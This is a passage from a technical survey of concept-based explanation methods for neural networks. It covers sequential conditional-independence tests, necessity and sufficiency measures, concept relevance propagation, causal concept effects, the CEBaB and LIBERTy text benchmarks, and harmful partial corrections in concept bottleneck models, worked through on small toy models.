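The effect of a concept can also depend on where it appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and made separate CAVs from examples with stripes only on the left and examples with stripes only on the right. For this class, the left-stripe CAVs scored highly, while the right-stripe CAVs often scored no differently from random CAVs. The ordinary "striped" CAV also scored highly, so its score did not show that position mattered. This is an interaction like the one in the gate model, with position as the second concept.

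A CAV can also depend on position by accident. In a convolutional network, an activation is a grid of positions with several channels at each. The analyst can arrange the CAV in the same grid and compute its length at each position. If nearly all the length is on the left, the CAV mostly measures the concept on the left. In the skin photographs, the CAV for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top. Flipping the example pictures at random made the classifier more accurate but changed this pattern only a little.

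### Three null hypotheses

A statistical test can take the other concepts into account explicitly. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, measure the amount of a concept in an input as the dot product of its activation and the concept's direction. The direction can be a CAV, or it can come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space. Let Y be the network's output for a class and Zⱼ the amount of concept j. There are three null hypotheses:

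- **Marginal:** Y is independent of Zⱼ, so knowing the amount of the concept says nothing about the output.
- **Conditional:** Y is independent of Zⱼ given the amounts of all the other listed concepts.
- **Local:** for one input and a chosen set S of other concepts, fixing concept j at its observed amount doesn't change the distribution of the output, once the concepts in S are fixed at theirs.

For example, "stick" may be associated with the output for "dog" because dogs often carry sticks, yet add no information about that output once "tail" and "paws" are known. The marginal hypothesis is then false, but the conditional one is true.

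Teneggi and Sulam prove that, even for a linear output, a slope of zero for a concept doesn't imply that the output is statistically independent of it, or vice versa. In the earlier example where grass always accompanies stripes, the output depends statistically on grass, although the slope for grass is 0. Conversely, suppose the logit is h = a + b, where b = e − a and e is noise independent of a. The slope for a is 1, but the logit equals e, so it is independent of a. A conditional test would detect the effect of a, because a changes the logit when b stays fixed.

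### Testing by betting

The tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before looking at the next input, choose the fraction v of the wealth to bet. Also choose a function ρ, learned from earlier inputs, that gives high values to combinations of output and concept amounts that are typical of real data.
3. Make a fake version of the next observation that satisfies the null hypothesis.
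4. Compute the payoff κ = tanh(ρ(real) − ρ(fake)), which lies between −1 and 1.
5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, and reject the null hypothesis if the result is at least 1/α, where α is the significance level.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real and fake observations are interchangeable, so the average payoff is 0 and no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α (20 at the 5% level) is then at most α. The analyst can therefore check the wealth after every input and stop as soon as it reaches this threshold, whereas checking and stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary t-test.

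Stronger evidence ends the test sooner. With v = 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4 in every round, the wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds.

The marginal test makes fakes by swapping the concept amounts of two inputs. The conditional test makes them by replacing the amount of concept j with a random draw from its distribution given the other concepts. The local test compares outputs for activations drawn with and without concept j fixed. In all three tests, ρ is the average similarity to earlier real observations minus the average similarity to earlier fakes, much like the concept density used for concept activation regions.

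### The peak, the switch and the gate

In the peak model, inputs with a = 0 and a = 0.5 have logits of 0 and 0.75. Swapping the amounts pairs a = 0 with a logit of 0.75, a combination the model never produces. A good ρ can distinguish such swapped pairs from real ones, so the marginal test will eventually reject the null hypothesis.

In the switch model, "good" and "bad" each appear equally often with positive and negative outputs. Swapping therefore creates no new combinations of word and output, so the marginal test has nothing to detect. The conditional test keeps b and the output fixed and redraws a. For the phrase "good", half of the draws give a = −1 with b = 1 and a logit of 1, a combination the model cannot produce.

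If ρ is 1 for possible combinations and 0 for impossible ones, each impossible fake has a payoff of tanh(1) = 0.76. With v = 0.5, ten impossible fakes raise the wealth above 20, and it takes about 20 phrases to get ten. A real test would need more phrases because it has to learn ρ along the way.

| Model, all inputs | Marginal test | Conditional test | Local test, with b fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
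| Peak | detects a | detects a | detects a at every input |
| Switch | misses a | detects a | detects a at every input |
| Gate | detects a | detects a | detects a only on horse-shaped bodies |

(The peak has no second concept, so its conditional and marginal tests are the same.)

The local test can detect that the missing stripes matter for the plain horse, even though the horse has a sensitivity of 0. With only the body shape fixed, the logit is 1 for half of the possible amounts of stripes, but it is always 0 once the lack of stripes is fixed too.

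These results depend on which inputs the analyst uses. If only 10% of the phrases contained "not", "good" would usually come with a positive output, and the marginal test would detect a in the switch as well. If all the phrases came from the positive class, the logit would always be 1, so no test could reject its null hypothesis. Unlike TCAV, these tests always need inputs whose outputs differ.

### Drawing one concept given the others

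The marginal test requires no model of the data, but the other two require sampling. For the conditional test, Teneggi and Sulam find images with similar amounts of the other concepts, pick one at random, favoring the most similar, and draw a value close to that image's amount of concept j. For the local test, they draw a set of concept amounts in the same way, then use the activation of the real image that best matches it. Using real activations avoids the unrealistic ones that long steps can produce.

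A poor sampler can cause false rejections. Suppose that a and b are strongly correlated and the output depends only on b. If the sampler draws a without conditioning on b, many fakes will combine amounts of a and b that rarely occur together. The function ρ can then distinguish the fakes from real samples without using the output, and the test will reject even though a has no effect.

This may have affected the experiments on photographs. The sampler always used an effective number of 2,000 images, and a larger number means weaker conditioning. One training set had only 9,469 images, so each draw used the equivalent of about a fifth of them, which is too many to match 19 other concepts closely. He and Sutherland (2026) warn in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* that existing sequential tests of this kind usually require the exact conditional distribution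 and become fragile when the analyst has to estimate it. They propose a version with far fewer false rejections caused by estimation errors.

The opposite problem occurs when two concepts always appear together. Each draw then returns the original amount, so the test can't reject the null hypothesis for either concept, even if the network relies on one of them.

### Experiments with known answers

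Teneggi and Sulam first used three normally distributed concepts and an output that depends on

β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃

They could draw from the exact distributions and ran each test 100 times on up to 1,000 samples. With a suitable kernel, the tests rejected true null hypotheses in no more than about 5% of runs, and they rejected false ones faster as the effect grew. The marginal test detected Z₂ even though Z₂ acts only through its product with Z₃. Z₂ was easier to detect than the switch because Z₃ averages 1 instead of 0, which gives Z₂ an effect on average.

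The conditional test never rejected with a linear kernel, no matter how large β₁ was, but it worked with a Gaussian kernel, which compares whole distributions. A linear kernel compares only the averages of products, which can be the same for different distributions. For example, if h = a and b is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, the average of h × a × b is 0 for both real and redrawn values of a.

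In the second experiment, a network counted coloured digits in images with over 99% accuracy. The product of the numbers of orange threes and green fives determined how many red threes an image was likely to contain. The local test detected this interaction in individual images: it found that green fives mattered to the predicted number of red threes only when the image contained orange threes. The conditional test needed enough data to rank concepts reliably. With only 100 samples, it ranked an irrelevant digit above green fives.

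Teneggi and Sulam contrast this with Grad-CAM, which highlights influential pixels and highlighted only the red threes. They say such maps can mislead users. But a network that counts red threes well probably looks at the red threes, and green fives matter only because they help predict how many there are. In that case, the heatmap describes the network's computation better than the test does. A conditional test holds only the listed concepts fixed, so it can still reject because of an unlisted concept that the network uses.

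### Experiments on photographs

Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 attributes per species, ten present and ten absent, on photographs of animals using eight vision-language models. They counted the ten highest-ranked attributes as important and compared them with the labels. The alternative was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a linear classifier trained to predict the class from the concept amounts.

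| Method | Agreement of rankings between models | F1 score against labels |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Conditional test | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Linear classifier | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The F1 score here is the share of the top ten attributes that are present, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. The conditional test scores barely higher. But as with Concept Gradient, agreement with labels is a weak test of importance, and here an absent attribute can also be important.

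On bird photographs, the local test scored 0.93 with one or two other concepts held fixed and 0.88 with four. Fixing more concepts leaves less for the tested one to explain. The scores are high partly because the attributes present in each image were those most typical of its species. Fixing one of them selects more birds of that species, which would usually raise the output even if the network ignored the attribute.

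All of these models had a linear classifier after the layer with the concepts, so the experiments on photographs also provide little evidence about whether the tests find interactions in real networks.

### A rejection has no direction or size

The null hypotheses are two-sided, so a rejection doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the output. It also doesn't show the size of the effect. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the tests reject, reasoning that stronger dependence is easier to detect. But they scale the Gaussian kernel to the typical distance between observations, so dividing every output by 1,000 wouldn't change the rejection time. A concept with a tiny but very consistent effect can therefore outrank one with a large but noisy effect.

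The analyst can estimate the direction and size of concept j's effect from outputs the local test already produces, by subtracting the average output without j fixed from the average with it fixed. Given the body shape, this difference is +0.5 for the zebra in the gate model and −0.5 for the plain horse. In the switch, it is +1 for both "good" and "not bad", because each word supports the positive result in its own context. As with integrated scores, the sign describes the effect of the amount of the concept already present.

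Another option is to measure how much worse a model predicts without a feature's own information. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares a model's loss before and after replacing an input feature with a value drawn conditional on the other features. An analyst could make the same comparison for a concept if they can put the redrawn concept value back into the activation.

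When testing many concepts, the analyst must also limit false discoveries. With m concepts, the first rejection requires a wealth of m/α, the second m/(2α), and so on. For 20 concepts at the 5% level, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and 133. These thresholds keep the expected share of false rejections among all rejections below 5% if each test is valid.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

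An analyst can condition on the class and measure how often zebras have stripes, or condition on the concept and measure how often striped animals are zebras. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) includes both measures in a framework that needs only the model's predictions and a concept label for each input.

They write h(x) for the prediction, which is +1 if the model predicts the class and −1 otherwise, and c(x) for the concept, from −1 (absent) to +1 (present). A measure of importance must satisfy three axioms:

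- Linearity: it is a sum over examples, where each term depends only on that example.
- Recursivity: splitting an example into two with the same prediction and concept value, and the same total probability, changes nothing.
- Similarity: it is high when h(x) and c(x) are close and low when they are far apart.

The first two imply that the measure is an average of some function of h(x) and c(x). Feng and colleagues choose that function in three ways. The symmetric measure is the average of h(x)c(x). The class-conditioned measure is the average of c(x) over inputs with h(x) = 1. It describes how necessary the concept is. The concept-conditioned measure is the average of h(x) over inputs that have the concept. It describes how sufficient the concept is.

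With all four combinations of two concepts equally common, the measures for concept a are:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Only a matters | 1 | 1 |
| Both concepts are necessary (gate) | 1 | 0 |
| Either concept is enough | 1/3 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 |

The measures distinguish the gate from a model that ignores body shape, although both have a TCAV score of 1 for stripes. But they don't detect the switch, because they evaluate each concept separately. Like TCAR, they measure association rather than effect.

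Feng and colleagues associate TCAV with necessity, and completeness with sufficiency. Their theorem about completeness is exact for a single concept that is either present or absent. Their theorem about TCAV is much narrower. It uses the average sensitivity instead of the count of signs, and assumes a linear last layer, activations of length 1 and a very high threshold for predicting the class. For the two quantities to differ by less than 0.1, the activations of all inputs in the class must lie within about 2.9 degrees of the output weights. The inputs are then nearly identical at that layer, so the amount of the concept in each one is almost the same as the slope. In an ordinary class, a concept can be present in every input and still have a slope of 0, so TCAV can't be relied on to measure necessity in general.

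The measures can help compare and correct models. On a dataset of labelled objects, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 87% accurate, but the forest's "cat" predictions were more strongly associated with tails and legs, and the regression's with eyes. Feng and colleagues also found 13 irrelevant concepts that were too common in CLIP's predictions for ten classes. They subtracted a tenth of each concept's text vector from the vectors of the classes it affected, which raised the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.704. This is modest evidence that the measures can find associations worth correcting.

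### Following relevance through chosen units

Concept Relevance Propagation is "conditional" in a different sense, because it holds no concept fixed and draws no new samples. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) starts from an existing method that traces a prediction backwards. That method treats the output value for the class as relevance, and each unit passes its relevance back to the units that contributed to it. The resulting pixel heatmap mixes all the concepts together.

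To separate the contributions of different concepts, the analyst chooses a class and one or more hidden-layer channels that represent a concept. During the backward pass, the method sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, so only relevance that flows through the chosen channels reaches the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows where the network detected the concept, and the sum of its values gives the concept's contribution to the prediction. In one picture of a dog, "fur" contributed more than "eye".

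The analyst doesn't have to collect example pictures, but does have to work out what each channel represents. Achtibat and colleagues do this by looking at the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, because the images that activate it most strongly may not be those in which the network uses it. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the most relevant channel responded to dots, and other relevant channels responded to red spots and black eyes. A plain heatmap had shown only that the head mattered most.

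The method can also show which channels below a chosen channel it depends on. For a picture of a bee-eater, one network's "animal on branch" channel depended on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

In the small network that computes the switch, hidden unit u₁ is active only for "good", and u₂ only for "not bad". The basic version of the backward pass, which divides relevance in proportion to contributions, gives a and b a relevance of 1 each for both phrases. Nothing cancels, but the analyst can't see the interaction from those two values alone. The analyst can see that the network treats the two phrases separately, because all of the relevance flows through u₁ for "good" and through u₂ for "not bad".

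This works well only if individual channels correspond to concepts. If "striped" is spread over many channels, selecting one channel captures only part of the concept, along with anything else that channel represents. Because the forward pass never changes, the heatmap divides up the existing output and doesn't show what the network would predict without the concept.

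## Estimating effects by changing the concept in the input

The direct way to find out what a network would predict without a concept is to remove the concept from the input and run the network again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a measure of importance. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept C on the output f is

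CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

The notation do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to "present", instead of selecting inputs in which it is already present. Like the interventional value function for Shapley values, CaCE therefore assigns no effect to a concept that is only correlated with the one the network uses.

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the same comparison for a single input:

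ICaCE = f(input with C changed) − f(original input)

Pfau and colleagues used individual effects like these as the ground truth for their image benchmarks. CaCE is the average of these effects over inputs, with every change taken in the same direction.

### Averaging brings cancellation back

In the small models, the analyst can compute every effect by hand:

| Model and change in a | Individual effects | Average | Average size |
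|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, −1 to 1 | 2 without "not", −2 with it | 0 | 2 |
| Gate, 0 to 1 | 1 on a horse-shaped body, 0 on any other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Peak, 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak, 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Peak, 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each individual effect is correct, including the 1 for the plain horse, where TCAV's sensitivity was 0. But the switch still has an average of 0. The CaCE is a weighted average of the effects in each subgroup,

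CaCE = (share without "not") × 2 + (share with "not") × (−2)

so it depends on how common each subgroup is. If only 10% of the phrases contained "not", the same model would have a CaCE of 1.6.

Reporting the effect separately for each subgroup solves the problem with the switch. The difference between the two effects, 2 − (−2) = 4, is the double difference that measures the interaction. An analyst who doesn't know which second concept matters can start with the average absolute value of the individual effects, which is 2 here and would be 0 for an irrelevant concept.

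Splitting the inputs into subgroups doesn't help with the peak, because a given change in the concept has the same effect on every input. The analyst has to compare several levels of the concept. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 have opposite effects, which shows the reversal. Comparing only levels 0 and 2 gives an effect of 0.

An appendix to *CEBaB* defines an absolute causal concept effect, which averages the absolute CaCE over all pairs of levels. For the peak with levels 0, 1 and 2, this is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. For the switch it is still 0, because the effects cancel across inputs before the formula takes the absolute value.

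### Making the changed inputs

The hard part is producing an input that differs only in the concept. Researchers who draw or assemble the images themselves can do this exactly. For example, Goyal and colleagues recoloured synthetic bars, and used photographs of bathrooms and showers with and without the same object pasted in.

For ordinary photographs, they used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). This network compresses an image into a short code, then rebuilds an image from the code, a class label and a concept label. The analyst can draw a random code and generate two images from it, one with the concept and one without, or encode a real image and generate its counterpart with the concept label flipped.

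The VAE learns from the same data as the classifier, so it may learn the same correlations. If cars and bicycles often appear together, for example, it may draw a car whenever it is given the label "bicycle". Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. In the first, the concept is the class label itself, which should have a large effect. In the second, it is a random label unrelated to the image, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, the effects were 0.152 and 0.003. The maximum was 0.2, because turning one digit into another can change at most two of the ten class probabilities by 1 each. If a VAE fails these checks, its estimates are probably wrong, but passing them doesn't prove the estimates are right.

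People or a language model can rewrite a text to change the concept. Researchers can also generate all the texts from a known causal model, then rerun the process with one concept changed. Analysts can avoid making new inputs by matching each original with a real input that has the other value of the concept but is otherwise similar.

### Confounded concepts in images

Goyal and colleagues varied how often a concept appeared in each of two classes and trained a new network each time. The table compares the true CaCE with three estimates. "Group difference" is the average output on images with the concept minus the average on images without it.

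| Images, and share with the concept in each class | True CaCE | VAE, two generated images | Group difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

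In the first row, the network ignores colour, yet colour has a TCAV score of 0.76. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. Counting signs probably contributes too, as in the similar test of ICS on coloured bars. TCAV and CaCE scores are also on different scales, with neutral values of 0.5 and 0 respectively.

TCAV did better at comparing networks. For the rooms, its scores correctly ranked all four networks by how much they depended on the object. The sizes of the scores were much less informative, since a rise from 0.94 to 1.00 corresponded to a doubling of the true effect.

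The VAE's estimates were less reliable when it changed real images. On the bars, this method gave 0.30 instead of 0.58 and 0.04 instead of 0.39. The method compares a real image with a generated one, so flaws in the generated image may count as part of the effect. Two generated images would probably share the same flaws.

Goyal and colleagues did not know the true effect for photographs of celebrities, so they used StarGAN, another image generator, as the reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training images were blonde, the estimated effect of blonde hair on classification as a woman was 0.52 with StarGAN and 0.59 and 0.51 with the two VAE methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tests on bars and rooms, because two generators can make similar mistakes.

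### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* was the first large test of concept explanations against individual effects in natural text. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambience or noise became positive, negative or unmentioned. This gave 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

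Three levels are enough to check for reversals. The table gives the average change in people's star ratings and in the predictions of BERT, a language model trained here to predict those ratings.

| Aspect | Negative to unmentioned, people | Same change, BERT | Unmentioned to positive, people | Same change, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Service | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
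| Ambience | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Every average effect is positive, so no aspect's effect reverses on average. The benchmark therefore tests how well methods estimate ordinary effects and doesn't show whether they can handle the peak or the switch.

BERT outputs a probability for each of the five ratings, so an individual effect is a list of five changes in probability. *CEBaB* compares this list with the explanation's prediction in three ways. Cosine distance compares only their directions, and is 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Euclidean distance measures the overall error, and the third measure compares only the sizes. Lower is better for all three.

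| Method | Direction | Overall | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on predicted aspect labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Regression on predicted aspect labels (S-Learner) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Removing the concept by projection (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Group difference | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Retraining the model to forget the concept (CausaLM) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
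| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Most of the methods did no better than matching, which was meant as a simple baseline. TCAV was no better than random guessing at estimating the direction of an effect, and worse than random guessing at estimating its size.

TCAV's poor result is largely due to how the researchers adapted it. They replaced the count of signs with sensitivities, and they trained the CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't. The direction for "food" therefore means roughly "this review talks about food", and TCAV makes the same prediction whether the food is changed to good or bad. Suppose adding praise and adding a complaint have exactly opposite effects. If the cosine between TCAV's prediction and the first effect is s, the cosine distances from the prediction to the two effects are 1 − s and 1 + s, which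 average 1 whatever s is.

TCAV's overall error of 0.82 probably means very little, even though it looks better. If a method predicted zero, its overall error and size error would both equal the size of the real effect. TCAV's overall error and size error are almost equal (0.82 and 0.78), and this, together with the direction score, suggests that its predictions were tiny. That would be unsurprising, because sensitivities are not in units of the concept. A CAV that separated good food from bad, used with a suitable step, might have done much better.

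Matching, regression and the group difference also received information about which change they had to predict, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM did not. INLP still had the best direction score, so the missing information can't explain all of the differences between the methods.

### Texts generated from a known causal model

Human edits only approximate what would have happened if the concept had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates its texts from structural causal models, in which an equation computes each concept from its causes and random noise. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, a template and a persona describing the invented author.

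To change a concept, the researchers keep the noise, template and persona fixed, set the concept to its new value, and recompute every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again, always choosing the most likely next word so that random wording doesn't add to the difference.

The interviews with nurses show how a change spreads. The equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

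rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. For a man (gender 1) with race coded as 0 and noise of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, so he works in psychiatry. For a woman (gender 0) with the same noise it is 1.2, so she works in intensive care. One of the published pairs has exactly these two departments, and the second interview describes critically ill patients instead of mental health.

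| Dataset | Texts | Prediction | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as age and department | 1,317 |
| Disease | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| Job applications | Personal statements | Three levels of quality | 8, such as race and education | 998 |

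Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated data, and used Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight explanation methods:

- One asks a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text.
- Five use matching. Two of these match on predicted concepts, and three on the similarity of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text.
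- LEACE removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept from the activations.
- ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for CAVs.

The benchmark has no separate score for TCAV, which contributes only the directions for ConceptSHAP.

### How close the estimates come

For individual effects, the error is the average of the three distances from *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues add a second measure, order-faithfulness, which checks, for each output class, whether the explanation correctly predicts which of two possible changes to the same input has the higher effect. A perfect score is 1.

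| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
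| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (disease posts, fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | n/a |

Even the best method gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its lead is also partly due to its encoder's similarity to one of the explained models. Both are DeBERTa models trained to predict the same label, and the method's error is lowest when explaining that model. For GPT-4o, the method is only slightly ahead of matching on concepts.

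The same method could fail on the switch. To estimate the effect of replacing "good" with a negative word, the method should match "good" with "bad". But an encoder trained on the output may place "good" closer to "not bad", because both are positive. The estimated effect would then be 0 instead of −2. Matching on the other concepts avoids this, as long as the list includes negation.

Edits by a language model did worse than every kind of matching, although earlier work had found them best on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both edit by changing as little as possible, so a language model can score well on a test based on human edits by imitating them. An editor also can't know that changing a nurse's gender should move the nurse to another department.

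This explanation is plausible for the nurses but doesn't fit the disease posts, where edits did worst, with an error of 0.67. Five of the seven symptoms in those posts don't influence any other symptom, so changing only the target symptom would usually be right. Incidental sentences also differ in the regenerated posts, which may account for some of the gap.

The choice of prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications and used the one that specified which concepts to hold fixed and which could change. They call it the best, but in their results a prompt that listed every concept without its causal role had a slightly lower error, 0.54 against 0.57. On the same three models, the fine-tuned encoder's average error was 0.28.

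### Ranking concepts by their average effects

For average effects, the benchmark tests whether a method ranks the concepts correctly. The score is the share of concept pairs in the correct order, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Violence | Disease | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
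| Edits by a language model | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| ConceptSHAP (fine-tuned models only) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

ConceptSHAP did worse than guessing on all three datasets. Each score for a single model is based on only 21 or 28 pairs of concepts, so small differences between methods mean little, but ConceptSHAP's results are consistently poor. This is perhaps because a concept's contribution to completeness can differ from its effect, as with the film reviews.

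The correct ranking can hide an interaction. Toker and colleagues average the individual effects before taking absolute values, so opposite effects cancel and a concept like the one in the switch would have an importance of 0. A method that ranked it first would lose points, so this part of the benchmark can't show whether a method detects effects that TCAV cancels.

Their sensitivity analysis avoids this flaw by taking the absolute value of each individual effect before averaging. They use it to argue that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models, probably because developers trained them to avoid bias. The full results make this explanation doubtful. On the interviews, Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including seniority and department, and GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models.

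### Edits that change too much

An edit can easily change more than the target concept. In one pair from *CEBaB*, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The ambience label changes from negative to unmentioned, but the rating rises from one star to five because the reviewer's whole opinion has changed.

Checking the labels of the other concepts catches some of these cases, but not this one, because "loved" expresses no opinion about any particular aspect. *CEBaB* also includes 176 pairs of edits with the same original review and the same goal. In most pairs, the two final ratings differed by at most one star. Differences of that size should matter little in averages over hundreds of reviews, but an individual effect of one star could be mostly noise.

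LIBERTy replaces human judgement with a fixed procedure. People rated the changed texts 4.4 out of 5 for being plausible versions of the originals, but they could find only 85% of the concept values in the job applications. If GPT-4o leaves a concept out of the text, changing its value may not change any information about it in the explained model's input.

### Effects of the network and effects of the world

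A more fundamental objection is that a concept can have an effect even if the network doesn't respond to it. For example, a model might predict violence from a nurse's department and ignore gender. In LIBERTy, changing the gender can change the department, so gender has an effect on the output. This total effect correctly measures how the prediction would differ if the nurse had been a woman in that invented world, but it doesn't show that the model uses gender.

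Goyal and colleagues instead define CaCE as the effect of changing one concept while leaving all the others as they were. This is the direct effect, which would be 0 in this example. Two studies can therefore report different CaCE values for the same concept and model without either being wrong. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts can't be changed alone, such as those that exclude each other. An analyst could also use LIBERTy's procedure to measure the direct effect, by giving GPT-4o the new gender with the old department.

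Toker and colleagues reply to a related objection, that their causal models don't match reality. They say this doesn't matter because the aim is to test explanations of a model, and an explanation should be correct even if the model learned something false about the world. That is a good defence of the benchmark, but it doesn't separate direct from total effects or guarantee that the method that scores best in the three invented worlds is best for real applications.

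### What the changes cost

Each edit in *CEBaB* cost 25 cents, or about 3,200 dollars for the 12,790 edited texts, not counting the cost of having five people label each text. Edits by a language model cost less, but each change to each input needs a separate call. LIBERTy's approach needs no annotators to create the pairs, but someone has to write the causal model, and nobody can rerun the process that produced existing texts.

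Matching is usually the easiest option for an analyst with real data. In LIBERTy, the explanation methods had 500 texts to learn from, without any changed versions. However, a match may differ from the original in ways nobody measured, and a rare combination of concepts may have no good match.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

Concept bottleneck models make changes of this kind part of normal use. They first predict a list of concepts from the input, then predict the output from the concepts, so a person can correct a wrong concept and get a new output. Many of them also have an extra channel for information that the listed concepts don't cover. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, show that a correction can make the output worse. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

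harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error before

The switch shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is given the phrase "good" but gets both concepts wrong, with a = −1 and b = −1. Its output ab is still correct, at 1. Correcting only a changes the output to −1, and correcting b as well brings it back to 1, so a test that corrected both concepts at once would not detect that correcting a alone makes the output wrong.

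The extra channel can increase the error even when the person corrects every listed concept. Suppose the output is a + 5(a − z)², where z is the extra channel and always equalled the predicted a during training. If the true a is 1 but the model predicts 0, then z is also 0 and the output is 0 instead of 1. Correcting a while z stays at 0 gives an output of 6, so the squared error rises from 1 to 25. A factor larger than 5 would increase the error further.

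Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting two conditions that earlier work proposed as safeguards. The first is that the extra channel holds all the information about the output that the listed concepts lack. The second is that information about each listed concept stays in that concept's own place.

In the experiments, corrections tended to do more harm to models with less complete concept lists. Training a model to perform well after all its concepts are corrected reduced the harm from correcting all of them, but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. Adding a penalty for every correction that increases the error made partial corrections harmful less often and by a smaller amount, while the models predicted concepts and outputs about as accurately as before.

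These results are evidence that the benefit of changing one concept depends on the state of the others. They don't prove that the concepts interact in the output, because errors can offset each other even in a sum. For example, if the output is a + b, the true values are a = 1 and b = −1, and the model predicts a = −1 and b = 1, its output of 0 is correct. Correcting only a changes the output to 2, which is wrong.

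The double difference distinguishes the switch from the sum. The switch outputs 1 with no corrections, −1 with either correction alone and 1 with both, so its double difference is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4. The sum outputs 0 with no corrections, 2 with only a corrected, −2 with only b corrected and 0 with both, so its double difference is 0 − 2 − (−2) + 0 = 0.

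## Choosing a method and checking its answer

The double difference detects the interaction in the switch, but it requires two concepts, so it can't detect the reversal in the peak. The total Sobol index assigns full importance to the concept in the peak but doesn't show that its effect reverses. Other methods have limitations too, so the choice depends on the question and on the analyst's data and access to the model.

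### What each method shows

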